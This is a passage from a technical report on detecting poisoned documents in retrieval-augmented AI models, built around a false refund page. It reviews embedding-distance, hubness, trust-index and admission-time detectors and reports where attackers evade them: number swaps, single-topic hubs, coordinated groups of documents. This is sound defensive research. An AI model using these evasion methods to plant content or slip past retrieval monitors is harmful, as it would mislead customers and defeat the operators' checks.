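The operator can also compare a planted chunk with documents it already trusts. Xian and colleagues built a detector that does this to screen documents before they enter the knowledge base. The detector needs clean documents for the questions the operator wants to protect, which for the retailer could be the existing pages about refunds.

The detector measures how far a new document's embedding is from the average of the clean ones, taking into account how much the clean ones vary in each direction. This is a version of the Mahalanobis distance:

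$$s(x) = (x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Here $x$ is the new embedding, $\mu$ is the average clean embedding and $\Sigma$ describes how the clean embeddings vary. Suppose clean embeddings typically deviate from the average by 0.1 in one direction and by 0.01 in another. A new embedding that is 0.05 from the average gets a score of $(0.05/0.1)^2 = 0.25$ if it deviates in the first direction and $(0.05/0.01)^2 = 25$ if it deviates in the second. Ordinary distance would treat the two deviations as equal. Estimates of $\Sigma$ are unstable when embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the researchers blend the estimate with a simpler one that treats all directions alike.

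The detector was tested on an attack that plants documents made by attaching unwanted information, such as personal data or a false diagnosis, to the text of a medical question. Across 225 combinations of knowledge base, embedding model, question set and attached information, the planted document ranked in the top 2 results for 58% to 100% of questions. The detector caught nearly all the planted documents in almost every setting. It also caught more than 95% of documents made by the *PoisonedRAG* method.

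That is strong evidence that attacks of this type leave a trace. Their documents consist of a question followed by other material, a structure that is rare in genuine documents. A false policy page, however, resembles a genuine one, so its embedding and its distance from the average should both be almost the same as those of the genuine page. If the genuine page passes the test, the planted one very probably will too.

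The threshold also flags some genuine documents. Xian and colleagues set it so that 5% of the clean reference documents exceed it. If the retailer's other genuine pages vary in the same way, about 500 of every 10,000 would need a manual check.

Solanki and colleagues compared several general-purpose detectors on 24 planted rules and the 60 genuine ones. DBSCAN and LOF, which flag points in sparse regions, found none of the planted rules, probably because hubs tend to lie in crowded regions. K-means clustering and Isolation Forest each found 13. A One-Class SVM, which learns a boundary around the genuine rules, found all 24 but also flagged one genuine rule.

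The researchers' own detector found all 24 planted rules with no false alarms. It combines a One-Class SVM with a check based on the system's three categories of rule. A genuine rule is closer to others in its own category than to the rest, whereas each planted rule mixed vocabulary from all three and was about equally far from each. The researchers set the threshold for this check using the gap they observed between the genuine and planted rules, and they haven't tested rules that stay within one category. The retailer's page would stay within one, since it is only about refunds.

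### Checking what the chunks claim

None of these detectors considers whether a chunk is true. Giri and colleagues built one that comes closer, which they call an evaluation agent. It uses natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The agent combines three quantities into a trust index:

$$T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1-P)$$

$F$ measures how well the retrieved documents support the answer, $C$ how well they agree with each other, and $P$ how likely they are to be poisoned. To estimate $P$, the agent checks for suspicious phrases, odd formatting, contradictions within or between documents, and embeddings far from the rest of the set. When $P$ is above 0.70, the agent also reduces $T$ by up to 40%. It flags the request if the resulting $T$ is below 0.5.

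The researchers tested it with Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They altered documents in four ways and then tried a random mixture of the four. Each run had 100 samples, 15 of them poisoned. They repeated the test on an assistant that retrieves from 40 secure-coding rules, with 12 poisoned samples in each run.

| Change to the document | Caught on TruthfulQA | Caught with coding rules |
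|---|---|---|
| Adds an instruction | 15 of 15 | 12 of 12 |
| Adds a contradicting statement | 8 of 15 | 0 of 12 |
| Adds a misleading qualifier | 3 of 15 | 0 of 12 |
| Swaps a name or number | 0 of 15 | 7 of 12 |
| Random mixture | 6 of 15 | 1 of 12 |

Replacing 30 with 14 on a refund page is a number swap, and the agent caught none of these on TruthfulQA. Such swaps can pass because their $P$ is low, averaging about 0.32 for documents with a swapped name or number. If the assistant repeats the false limit faithfully and the retrieved chunks mostly agree, $F$ and $C$ might both be 0.9. The trust index is then about 0.85, well above the 0.5 cutoff. With the same $F$ and $C$, a document containing an added instruction, for which $P$ averaged about 0.99, would score about 0.42, and the agent would flag it.

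The agent did catch 7 of the 12 swaps in the coding rules, probably because a changed identifier or value conflicted with other rules in the prompt. It also raised 17 false alarms in that run. The retailer's planted page could cause a similar conflict if the system also retrieved the genuine 30-day policy. But genuine pages can contradict each other too, for example when sale items have a shorter return period, and a contradiction doesn't show which page is wrong.

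On the random mixture, the agent caught 6 of the 15 poisoned samples on TruthfulQA, with no false alarms. Its recall, the share of poisoned samples it caught, was 40%. Giri and colleagues describe this as a ceiling on what surface signals can detect. But with only 15 samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 64%. Recall also depends on the mixture, and would be near zero if an attacker used only swaps and 100% if they used only instructions.

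The mixture can exceed 40%. In a separate test on a different split of the data, raising the same model's threshold increased recall from 41% to 58% but reduced the share of correct alarms from 96% to 72%. The count also somewhat understates the agent's performance, because a poisoned document counts as missed even when the system never retrieved it.

The agent generalised poorly to FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark. It was right 73% of the time, while labelling every sample clean would have scored about 85%. It also added about 14.7 seconds to each request on a CPU, which is too long for live customer chat. The researchers expect a GPU to cut this to under 2 seconds.

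### Absent, weak or never collected

Some measurements would not show that the refund page is false. Login, permissions, latency and errors all look normal because the request is genuine, so measuring them more precisely wouldn't help. Perplexity and vector length depend on a chunk's form, so they can't distinguish a fluent false page from a true one.

Contrast between scores, distance from clean documents and disagreement between chunks can be very strong signals of planted text tailored to a question, but they probably weaken towards zero as the planted page comes to resemble the genuine one. Disagreement is the most promising signal for the retailer because it comes from the false number itself, but it appears only when the system retrieves both pages.

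Other signals exist, but many systems don't collect them. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires a record of the type of operation, the provider and the type of any error. It recommends recording the model's name, the number of tokens and the reason the model stopped. Recording the text of prompts and answers is optional, with a warning that the text is likely to contain personal information. A log that follows the defaults could show that the model stopped normally after 180 tokens, but not that its answer to a customer gave the limit as 14 days.

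OpenTelemetry also has a field for retrieved documents, and its example gives each document's ID and similarity score but not its text. The IDs and scores would be enough to run the gap and dispersion detectors, but not to check what a chunk claims.

Microsoft's audit records for Copilot list the user, the time, the application and the files that Copilot accessed, but the published list of common properties doesn't include similarity scores or the text of the chunks. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft states that the audit log keeps only an ID for the conversation transcript, although a separate security product tries to retrieve the text. Such a record could list the planted page as a file the assistant read, but if someone had since changed the page back to 30 days, the record wouldn't show what the page said when the customer asked.

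The most useful check the retailer lacks is a comparison with the correct refund limit. Giri and colleagues conclude that catching swapped facts requires knowledge from outside the retrieved documents, such as a structured database. No public database contains this retailer's refund limit, but the retailer could store it separately and compare it with any refund period the assistant gives. That check could catch the false limit in the first affected answer, before a pattern builds up over many questions or a customer notices. It would work only for facts the retailer had listed in advance.

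## Can the pattern be seen across many retrievals?

The records for the shoes, present and jacket questions each look ordinary, but all three list the same chunk. A chunk can't reach many users without appearing in many top-k lists, so counting how often each chunk appears reveals the fan-out. If 200 of the retailer's 2,000 daily questions concern refunds and the planted page comes up for 60% of them, it appears in 120 lists a day.

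An operator can take these counts from its logs if they include the IDs of the retrieved chunks. It can also run a set of sample questions against the index and count the results, which needs no logs and can be done before customers ask anything.

### How Cisco's scanner works

Cisco's Adversarial Hubness Detector, an open-source scanner from February 2026, runs sample questions and records the stored items nearest to each. In the tests that Habler and colleagues describe, it ran 10,000 questions and recorded the 20 nearest items for each. For half of the questions it used stored items picked at random, and for the other half it used the centres of clusters of stored items. The scanner can also use real questions if the operator has them.

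Each appearance adds to an item's count, with more weight for a high rank or a close match. The result is the item's hub rate, which is roughly the share of questions that retrieve it. The scanner then asks how far each rate is from the typical one, using a z-score based on medians. In its usual form, for an item with hub rate $h_i$, this is

$$z_i=\frac{h_i-\text{median}(h)}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

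where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the items' rates from the median rate. The constant makes the result comparable to an ordinary z-score when the data are bell-shaped.

Medians are useful here because a strong hub distorts averages. Suppose seven chunks have hub rates of 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 4% and 40%. The average is 8% and the standard deviation is about 13%, so the last chunk is only 2.4 standard deviations above average. The median is 3% and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1%, which gives the same chunk a score of 25.

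The second main measurement is spread. The scanner groups the sample questions into clusters, which serve as topics, and checks how evenly an item's retrievals are distributed among them. If $p_j$ is the share of the item's retrievals that come from topic $j$, and there are $n$ topics, the spread is the normalised entropy

$$S=-\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}p_j\ln p_j$$

A topic with no retrievals adds nothing to the sum. The spread is 0 when all the retrievals come from one topic and 1 when every topic contributes equally. Here are four invented chunks, each with 100 retrievals over four topics:

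| Chunk | Refunds | Delivery | Sizes | Opening hours | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal hub | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1.00 |
| Page on refunds and delivery | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Genuine refund policy | 96 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Planted refund page | 97 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |

For the planted page, the refund questions contribute $0.97\times0.030\approx0.030$ and each of the other three topics contributes $0.01\times4.605\approx0.046$. The sum is 0.168, and dividing it by $\ln 4\approx1.386$ gives 0.12.

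The scanner combines the z-score, the spread and several smaller signals into one suspicion score. By default, the z-score has a weight of 1 and the spread has a weight of 0.3. A wide spread raises an item's score, so the spread adds very little to the score of the planted refund page.

The scanner also checks stability, one of its smaller signals, by adding random noise to the question embeddings and counting retrievals again. A hub in a central position should keep most of its retrievals. In the tests, the counts for carefully optimised hubs changed by less than 4%, while those for cruder hubs, made by averaging document embeddings, changed by up to 68%.

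### Results on planted hubs

Habler and colleagues tested the scanner on two image collections and one collection of financial texts, each with about 5,000 items. They added 10 hubs to each image collection and 5 to the texts, optimised to match a wide variety of questions. They counted how many hubs appeared at the top of the scanner's list, since a person has to review whatever it flags.

In each of the two image collections, reviewing the top 10 items (0.2%) would have found 9 of the 10 hubs. Reviewing the top 20 (0.4%) would have found all 10, along with 10 false alarms. In the text collection, the 5 planted hubs were the top 5 items.

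On one of the image collections, the z-score alone put 8 hubs in the top 10, and adding the spread measurement brought in the other 2. The full combination of signals found 9, so the additional signals didn't improve on the z-score and spread together.

The researchers also checked for false alarms by running the scanner on one million passages from MS MARCO, with nothing planted. Of these, 99% scored no more than 2.3 and 99.9% no more than 5.0. Every passage they flagged for review scored below 10, while the planted hubs in the smaller collections had scored 13 to 17. They suggest investigating anything above 10.

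This comparison offers limited support for the cutoff because the two sets of scores come from very different distributions. With 10,000 questions and 20 results each, an item in a collection of 5,000 appears 40 times on average. A passage in a collection of one million appears 0.2 times on average, and at least 80% never appear. The median and the MAD of the larger collection are therefore both zero, so its z-scores depend on what the software substitutes for a zero divisor. Planting a few hubs among the million passages would have tested the cutoff better.

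The audit gives an idea of the workload. Reviewing the top 0.1% of a million passages means reading 1,000 of them, which would take about 33 hours at two minutes each. A fixed cutoff of 10 would have spared the reviewers all of that reading, assuming the cutoff also catches real hubs at this scale.

### Hubs that stay within one topic

Unlike most of the hubs in these tests, the planted refund page matches questions about only one topic. The single-topic hubs that Habler and colleagues built had an average spread of 0.06, compared with 0.92 for the universal hubs. Measuring spread therefore barely helps to find single-topic hubs.

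The researchers then put 10 topic-specific hubs in a collection with 15 harmless universal hubs and scanned it with questions on all subjects. With a review list of 10 items, the scan found none of the topic-specific hubs because harmless universal hubs filled the list.

However, the topic-specific hubs still ranked near the top of the list. Their AUROC was 0.995, which means that each outscored 99.5% of the clean items on average. In a collection of 5,000, about 25 clean items would rank above a typical planted hub, and 15 of those could be the harmless hubs. A reviewer who read the top 50 items might well have found most of the planted ones.

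The scan found all 10 once it was limited to questions on the targeted topic, where a planted page stands out more. If a tenth of the retailer's questions are about refunds, a planted page that comes up for 60% of those comes up for only about 6% of all questions. In a global scan, it ranks below a universal hub that comes up for 20% of questions on every subject. In a scan of refund questions alone, the planted page ranks above the hub, at 60% to 20%.

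The operator has to choose which topic to scan, though. It can scan every topic, using document labels or clusters of questions, but each scan produces its own review list. Twenty topics with 10 items each would mean up to 200 items to read.

Topic-specific hubs also survive defences meant to suppress popular items without removing them. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* tested one such defence, the querybank correction described earlier. The correction reduced a universal hub's first-place rate from 85% of queries to zero. But hubs aimed at clusters of similar captions still ranked first for 95% of their target queries, down from 100%, because the bank of ordinary queries contained too few that resembled the targets.

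The correction also takes a lot of computation, because the operator has to recalculate it whenever the collection changes. If the operator recalculates only occasionally, each new hub stays uncorrected until the next update.

An attacker can also spread retrievals across a group of planted documents, so that no single one is retrieved unusually often. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* tested this by adding 40 or 60 documents aimed at one topic to a collection of 2 million Wikipedia documents. The system retrieved at least one of them for more than 70% of new questions on the topic. Two detectors based on hubness, with thresholds set to flag about 1% of clean documents, caught none of the planted ones. The retailer's attacker, however, has only one page, which must be retrieved often to do much harm.

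Habler and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the scanner works may try to evade it, and that it may miss items with few retrievals. They leave tests against such attackers to future work.

### Choosing the sample questions

The count also depends on which questions the operator uses. Li and colleagues tested a simple detector that uses a small sample of the stored embeddings as questions. It counts how often each entry appears in the results and removes any entry whose count is more than twice the median among entries that appear at least once.

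They tested the detector on two versions of their attack, each of which added malicious entries amounting to about 1% of the database. The first version placed the entries according to the positions of the stored documents. On the HotpotQA database, the detector cut the share of top-10 results that were malicious from 77% to 7%. The second version placed the entries according to public collections of questions, and the share fell only from 93.4% to 91.9%.

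The second set of entries lay closer to users' questions than to stored documents, so a scan that used documents as questions rarely found them. Cisco's scanner could also miss such entries when it samples only documents and cluster centres. The retailer would do better to use a few thousand real customer questions, including enough about each important topic.

Computing time isn't much of an obstacle to scanning. Li and colleagues needed 2,000 to 25,000 seconds (about half an hour to seven hours) to scan their databases with exact search, but only 2 to 6 seconds with HNSW, a common type of approximate index. An operator could easily run the scan every night, although the harm done between scans also depends on how many people ask about the poisoned chunk's topic.

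### Popular pages and false pages

If the retailer scans its index with last week's refund questions, the planted page and the genuine refund policy should both rank near the top. In the earlier example the two pages had spreads of 0.12 and 0.15, and their hub rates could be equally close.

Cisco's scanner has a topic-aware mode that flags an item when it is far more popular within one topic than elsewhere. Any well-written policy page that keeps to its subject also fits that description, so popularity alone can't distinguish a correct page from a false one.

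In Cisco's announcement of the scanner, Chang, Habler and Narajala recommend scanning a flagged document for malicious content. That scan could expose a hidden instruction but not a false refund limit.

*Semantic Chameleon* tried comparing how often a document is retrieved for sensitive questions and for ordinary ones. Its planted documents were meant to be retrieved only for sensitive questions, such as how to bypass a login. With a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the method caught 67% of them in a collection of Wikipedia articles and 17% in a collection about computer security, where genuine documents are also retrieved mainly for sensitive questions. The paper estimates fewer than 10 alerts a day, but that figure is 0.01% of the documents in each collection, so it assumes each document is checked once a day.

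The method would do little for the retailer, even if it treated refund questions as sensitive, because the true page and the false one are both retrieved almost only for refund questions.

It still makes sense to check the most frequently retrieved passages first. In the *HypRAG* test described earlier, all the search results came from about 2,550 of the 100,000 passages, so a reviewer would have needed to check only those. A retailer with a few hundred pages might need to check only a few dozen to cover most of its answers, but the reviewer would have to know the retailer's real policies.

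### Checking a chunk before it enters the index

A scan finds a hub only after the hub has become retrievable. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) propose measuring hubness when a document arrives instead. The system keeps a fixed set of sample questions, called sentinels, and calculates what share of them would retrieve the new document. If the share is above a threshold, the system holds the document for review.

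The test used 100,000 documents about finance, medicine and science, and 5,571 sentinel questions. The threshold was 0.07% of the sentinels, or about 4 questions. On average, a document in a collection of this size appears in the top 10 for only about 0.5 sentinel questions, so the threshold is several times the average.

The check caught all the universal hubs and, at its main test setting, all the hubs aimed at one topic. When the researchers converted the optimised embeddings into text, the check caught 91% of the hubs on average over five runs, with a range of 79% to 100%. The table shows how often it held up harmless documents.

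| Harmless documents | Number tested | Held for review |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 2,000 | 1.2% |
| Definitions and overviews | 1,500 | 1.1% |
| Wikipedia passages on other subjects | 1,500 | 0% |
| Natural hubs | 1,000 | 86% |

On a second collection of general web text, the check held 94% of the natural hubs, the 1% of documents that came up most often in ordinary searches. The researchers conclude that the statistic can't separate natural hubs from planted ones, and that someone has to judge each document by its source.

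This check would probably catch the retailer's planted page. If a tenth of the sentinels were about refunds and the page came up for 60% of those, its score would be 6%, more than 80 times the threshold. A smaller knowledge base would need a higher threshold, because each document takes a larger share of the results, but the page would still have one of the highest scores. The genuine policy and each new version of it would also score high. If staff got used to approving refund pages, they might approve the false one too.

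Scoring a document and updating the sentinels' thresholds took only 0.9 milliseconds, or 3.1% of the roughly 29 milliseconds for the whole ingestion process.

Pathak and Sharma also tried a separate threshold for each topic and found no reliable benefit, which seems to contradict Cisco's result. Cisco's global scan failed because its review list had only 10 places, which other hubs could fill. A fixed threshold has no such limit, which is one likely reason for the difference. In Pathak and Sharma's main test, a topic-specific hub that came up for 59% of the questions on its topic also came up for 6.6% of all sentinels. That is nearly 100 times the threshold, so the hub would be flagged however many other documents scored higher.

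The researchers' explanation is that questions on most topics lie in a similar direction in the embedding space, so a page that is popular within one topic also stands out overall. They found an exception in a small, isolated set of questions about COVID-19, where an effective hub escaped both kinds of threshold. Detection also depended on the embedding model. With E5-large, the global check caught only 58% of topic-specific hubs.

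Their paper leaves out attackers who adapt to the check. Two months later, *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, August 2026) showed that such attackers can defeat it. A group of documents, each retrieved too rarely to be flagged, could together fill the results for one chosen question. Pathak and Sharma's best detector trained on information available at admission caught 4.2% of these groups at a 1% false alarm rate. It couldn't tell them from genuine batches of documents on a niche subject.

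### Detectors in the military-policy study

Solanki and colleagues compared detectors that check where a rule's embedding lies relative to the genuine rules, rather than counting retrievals. They also measured how well each detector protected the prompts the model received.

K-means and Isolation Forest, which had found only about half of the planted rules, left planted rules in most prompts. With either in place, the prompt was free of them for about 45% of orders when few rules had been planted, and for only 10% to 20% when many had been. The One-Class SVM kept nearly all prompts clean, and the researchers' detector kept all of them clean while adding about 7 milliseconds per order.

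This system permanently deletes any rule it flags, so the One-Class SVM would also remove the one genuine rule it wrongly flagged. If the retailer copied the design, a false alarm on the genuine refund policy would delete the correct limit and could leave the planted page as the only source.

Counting retrievals might have exposed the planted rule, which came up for 17 of 20 orders. The researchers didn't try this, so we don't know whether some genuine rules came up almost as often. Their detector, like Cisco's spread measurement, depends on planted text being unusually broad, and they leave paraphrased rules and adaptive attackers to future work.

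### Telling the two refund pages apart

To tell a false page from an equally popular true one, the retailer could look for a sudden change in which chunks are retrieved for a topic. If the genuine policy has appeared in about 120 refund answers a day for months, and on Tuesday a page nobody had seen before also appears in 120, the new page is worth checking. *Semantic Chameleon* describes a monitor for sudden jumps in a document's retrievals but doesn't test it, because that would require watching a system over a long period.

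A real policy update would cause the same jump. Refund policies might change a few times a year, so the retailer could check every jump, but information on topics such as current discounts might change every week.

An attacker who edits the genuine page causes no jump in retrievals. The edited chunk may still appear 120 times a day, with a different figure in its text. To notice this, the system has to record when a chunk's text changes, for example by storing a hash, a short value calculated from the text. A change to one of the most often retrieved chunks could then trigger a review.

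The age of a chunk is another clue, but treating newer pages as more reliable is risky. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) studied outdated documents that override a model's correct answers, which happened on 16 of 66 questions for GPT-4o and 27 of 77 for Claude. Preferring the most recent document reduced both counts to zero when the dates were right, but this method never selected the up-to-date document when the dates were wrong. The retailer's planted page is newer than the genuine policy, so this rule would favour it even with accurate dates. A recent arrival is a reason to check a page, and the date should come from the index's own records because an attacker can write any date in the text.

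Pathak and Sharma built a monitor that runs after retrieval and looks for questions whose results are mostly recent documents that hardly any other questions retrieve. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught all the coordinated groups that had slipped past the admission check, while genuine new uploads passed because many different questions retrieved them. The planted refund page looks like a useful new upload to this monitor because many customers ask about refunds. The researchers say the signal weakens when the target has real demand.

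The source of a chunk could settle many of these cases. A refund limit from the policy team deserves more trust than one from a wiki comment or a crawled web page. But Pathak and Sharma calculate that rejecting every document from an untrusted source, based on source alone, would keep false alarms at 1% only if the operator had already marked 99% of the harmless sources as trusted. Requiring a trusted source only for popular documents would take much less work. They recommend combining the two checks but haven't tested the combination.

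The retailer can also compare each newly popular chunk with the official refund policy. Checking for contradictions during a customer's chat may be too slow, as the 14.7 seconds per request in Giri and colleagues' test suggests, but this comparison would have to run only once for each new or changed chunk. It would reveal that the refund period is 14 days on one page and 30 on the other, and the retailer could use the source of each page to decide which to believe. If the attacker had edited the official page, there might be no second page to contradict it, and the retailer would have to rely on the record of who changed the page and when.

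## How many interactions are affected before someone notices?

If nobody regularly checks the knowledge base, the retailer will probably learn about the false 14-day limit from a customer. That customer has to doubt the answer, complain, and reach an employee who looks for the source of the error. The number of other customers who get a wrong answer first depends mostly on how often a wrong answer leads to all three steps.

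### Counting to the first report

Multiplying the number of relevant questions a day by the retrieval rate, $r$, and the adoption rate, $s$, gives the number of affected interactions a day. Of the retailer's 200 daily refund questions, suppose that 60 depend on the time limit. That is 3% of all 2,000 questions. If the system retrieves the planted page for 60% of them, and the page changes half of those answers, the daily count is

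$$2{,}000 \times 0.03 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 18$$

These numbers are illustrative. An $s$ of 0.5 is within the range estimated earlier for a plain false statement, and an $r$ of 0.6 is based on the assumption that the page is worded much like the genuine policy.

The detection probability, $p$, is the chance that one affected interaction leads to a report that exposes the poisoning. Suppose $p$ is the same for every affected interaction and the interactions are independent. Then the chance that none of the first $n$ leads to such a report is $(1-p)^n$, and the first such report comes, on average, at affected interaction $1/p$. If $p$ is 0.5%, that is the 200th, which the retailer reaches after about 11 days.

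Individual cases vary widely around that average. In half of them, the report comes by the 139th affected interaction, within about 8 days. In 5% of cases, it comes after more than about 598 affected interactions, which takes over a month.

| $p$ | Average | Median | Exceeded in 5% of cases | Average time at 18 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 56 days |
| 0.5% | 200 | 139 | 598 | 11 days |
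| 1% | 100 | 69 | 299 | 6 days |
| 5% | 20 | 14 | 59 | 1 day |

The average count depends only on $p$. A retailer with ten times the traffic would get its first useful report in about one day instead of 11 days, but 200 customers would still have received a wrong answer by then. A lower $r$ or $s$ also gives the retailer more time without changing the count.

Staff may not act on one complaint. If they need three before they suspect a common cause, the average rises to $3/p$, or 600 affected interactions over about 33 days. In 5% of cases, it would take more than about 1,260 interactions, or ten weeks.

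The count also rises by 18 interactions a day while staff investigate, from the last report until they remove the page. For the retailer this adds few interactions, but a company with 1,800 affected interactions a day would get its first report within three hours, on average, and a two-day investigation would then add 3,600 more.

### Noticing a wrong answer

The value of $p$ combines three chances:

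$$p = p_{\text{notice}} \times p_{\text{report}} \times p_{\text{trace}}$$

A user has to notice that the answer may be wrong and report it. Staff then have to trace the problem to the knowledge base instead of attributing it to a random model error.

Little research measures the first chance directly. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies relevant to assistants that speak for a company or institution, and found that direct studies of such assistants in real settings were rare. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, meaning whether the answer affected the user's decision, and few measured whether the user had any doubts.

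Experiments with deliberately wrong answers give a rough idea of how often users notice errors. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and an optional chatbot, and used hidden prompts to vary whether the chatbot was right. In one experiment with 359 participants, those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. They rejected about 20% of its wrong advice and about 7% of its correct advice, so only about 13 percentage points of the rejections seem to be due to the errors.

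Wrong advice also left people worse off than no advice. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that participants got about 46% of the answers right without help and about 31% when the chatbot was wrong. Participants could have worked out the correct answers from the problems themselves, but a retailer's customers have no way to work out its refund limit, so those who don't already know it would probably notice a wrong answer less often.

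Users don't reliably become more suspicious when an answer is wrong, either. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), participants answered 67% of questions correctly when the assistant was right and 25% when it was wrong. They asked more follow-up questions and spent more time on the questions where it was right, possibly because the correct answers seemed less intuitive. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 77 participants received answers containing planted misinformation while working on three tasks. Among those who relied heavily on the model, a typical pattern was to hesitate, ask a follow-up question and then accept the false answer.

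People question answers more often in ordinary conversations. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify 368,644 replies to checkable answers in two public collections of chatbot conversations. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

That figure is probably too high for the retailer. It leaves out users who read the answer and left, as a customer might after reading that the refund deadline has passed. It also includes people who questioned correct answers. When a customer asks the assistant "Are you sure?", the system may retrieve the planted page again.

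Short exchanges probably get less scrutiny than long ones. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude. Users who refined their request over several turns were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not. A customer who asks one question about a refund is more like the users who did not refine their request, although the sample contained only conversations with several exchanges.

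Users are more likely to notice an error if they know the subject. People interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) mostly thought they could recognise ChatGPT's errors, especially on subjects they knew. A regular customer may remember that the limit is 30 days, and another may have it printed on a receipt.

A general warning under the chat window would probably not lead many more users to notice the error. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, medical students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes treated its diagnostic advice the same way as students who saw no warning.

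### Opening the source

Few people follow the links in an answer:

- In March 2025, Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults. They clicked on a source inside Google's AI summaries only 1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*.
- Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed 258,935 queries to Asta, a research assistant that uses RAG. In its question-answering tool, users clicked through to a cited paper from 5.5% of the reports that a language model rated as high quality and 3.8% of those it rated as low quality.
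- Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even on the system where they checked most, they clicked on only about 12% of references.
- In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), an answer with a single citation led to a check in 24 cases out of 96. People who checked more also tended to trust the answers less.

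The last two figures are higher, but they come from experiments, and the students knew their task was to judge accuracy. Surveys may also overstate checking. In *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations, 86.7% of respondents said they verified citations, while 41.5% admitted to risky practices. The paper interprets this as evidence that people overreport their diligence.

For the planted refund page, even these low rates overestimate $p_{\text{notice}}$, because the link leads to the same false limit. Following it would help only if the customer noticed something odd about the page's origin, such as a wiki comment presented as company policy, or compared the page with another source.

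### Reporting it

Most people who get an answer don't rate it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), and about 2% of conversations had at least one rating.

Users of other deployed systems give feedback at similar rates. Asta's users rated fewer than 2% of reports. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), users of a public tool that comments on research papers disliked 283 comments, or 1.0%. *chATLAS* (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAG assistant for internal documents at the physics laboratory CERN. Feedback through its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons was still sparse after more than two years of continuous use.

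These rates cover all answers, good and bad, so they don't measure how likely someone who notices an error is to report it. Anthropic researchers point out in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that people choose whether to rate an answer, and may be more likely to do so when it was especially helpful or bad.

The Google data allow a rough estimate of that chance. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect dissatisfaction in what developers typed next, and it classified about 7% of turns, or around 2,500, as negative. Even if all 200 ratings were thumbs-down for answers that annoyed the developer, only about 8% of those answers would have received one. A customer who has lost the price of a pair of shoes has a stronger reason to complain than a developer with a poor code suggestion, and can also call or write to the retailer.

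The same method could help an operator find complaints that users never formally submit. It detected positive or negative sentiment on about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the rate of explicit ratings. But it works only if the user sends a follow-up message, and a customer who believes the false limit may not send one.

People report much more often when asked. In a trial described in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 11 participants were instructed to submit feedback after each completed analysis. They submitted 96 forms over 111 conversations, and each user's ratio of forms to conversations was between 67% and 100%. These were a few specialists in a study, so a retailer couldn't expect the same from its customers, but it might from employees using an internal assistant.

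### From a complaint to the faulty page

Staff still have to trace a report to the knowledge base. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes thumbs ratings and short comments as noisy, sparse and mostly limited to accepting or rejecting an answer. A thumbs-down on the shoes answer could mean that the limit is wrong, or just that the customer dislikes the policy. A comment such as "Your website says 30 days" would be far more useful.

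Even when a complaint is clear, staff may blame the language model, because models sometimes invent facts. An employee might apologise, approve the refund and close the ticket as a hallucination without checking the knowledge base. None of the studies here measures how often staff investigate the retrieved text, so $p_{\text{trace}}$ is the least certain of the three chances.

Suppose that 20% of affected customers notice the error, 10% of those report it, and staff trace a quarter of the reports to the planted page:

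$$p = 0.20 \times 0.10 \times 0.25 = 0.005$$

This gives the 0.5% used above. The first value is roughly the share of wrong advice that people rejected in the chatbot experiment, the second is slightly above the estimate from the Google data, and the third is a guess.

The result changes a lot with the assumptions. If only 5% of customers notice the error and 8% of those report it, $p$ falls to 0.1% and the average count rises to 1,000. On an internal help desk where half the employees know the policy, a fifth of those report the error, and staff trace half the reports, $p$ is 5% and the average is 20. If the retailer's customers reported about 86% of the errors they noticed, matching the rate at which participants in the genomics trial gave feedback, $p$ would be 4.3% and the average would be 23.

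The wrong answers can continue after someone finds the page. *chATLAS* updates its index of CERN's main wiki weekly. If the retailer did the same and corrected the page only at its source, the index would keep the false version for another 3.5 days on average, affecting 63 more customers.

### Where independence fails

The formula $1/p$ assumes that each affected interaction has the same, independent chance of exposing the error. It is fairly robust to differences between users. For example, if a fifth of customers have a 2.5% chance of exposing the error and the rest have none, the average chance is still 0.5%. As long as customers arrive in random order, the first report comes at the 200th interaction on average.

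Differences between falsehoods are more serious. Suppose that one poisoned page has a $p$ of 0.9%, because many customers know the right answer, and another has a $p$ of 0.1%, because hardly anyone can check it. The average $p$ is 0.5%, but the average count is

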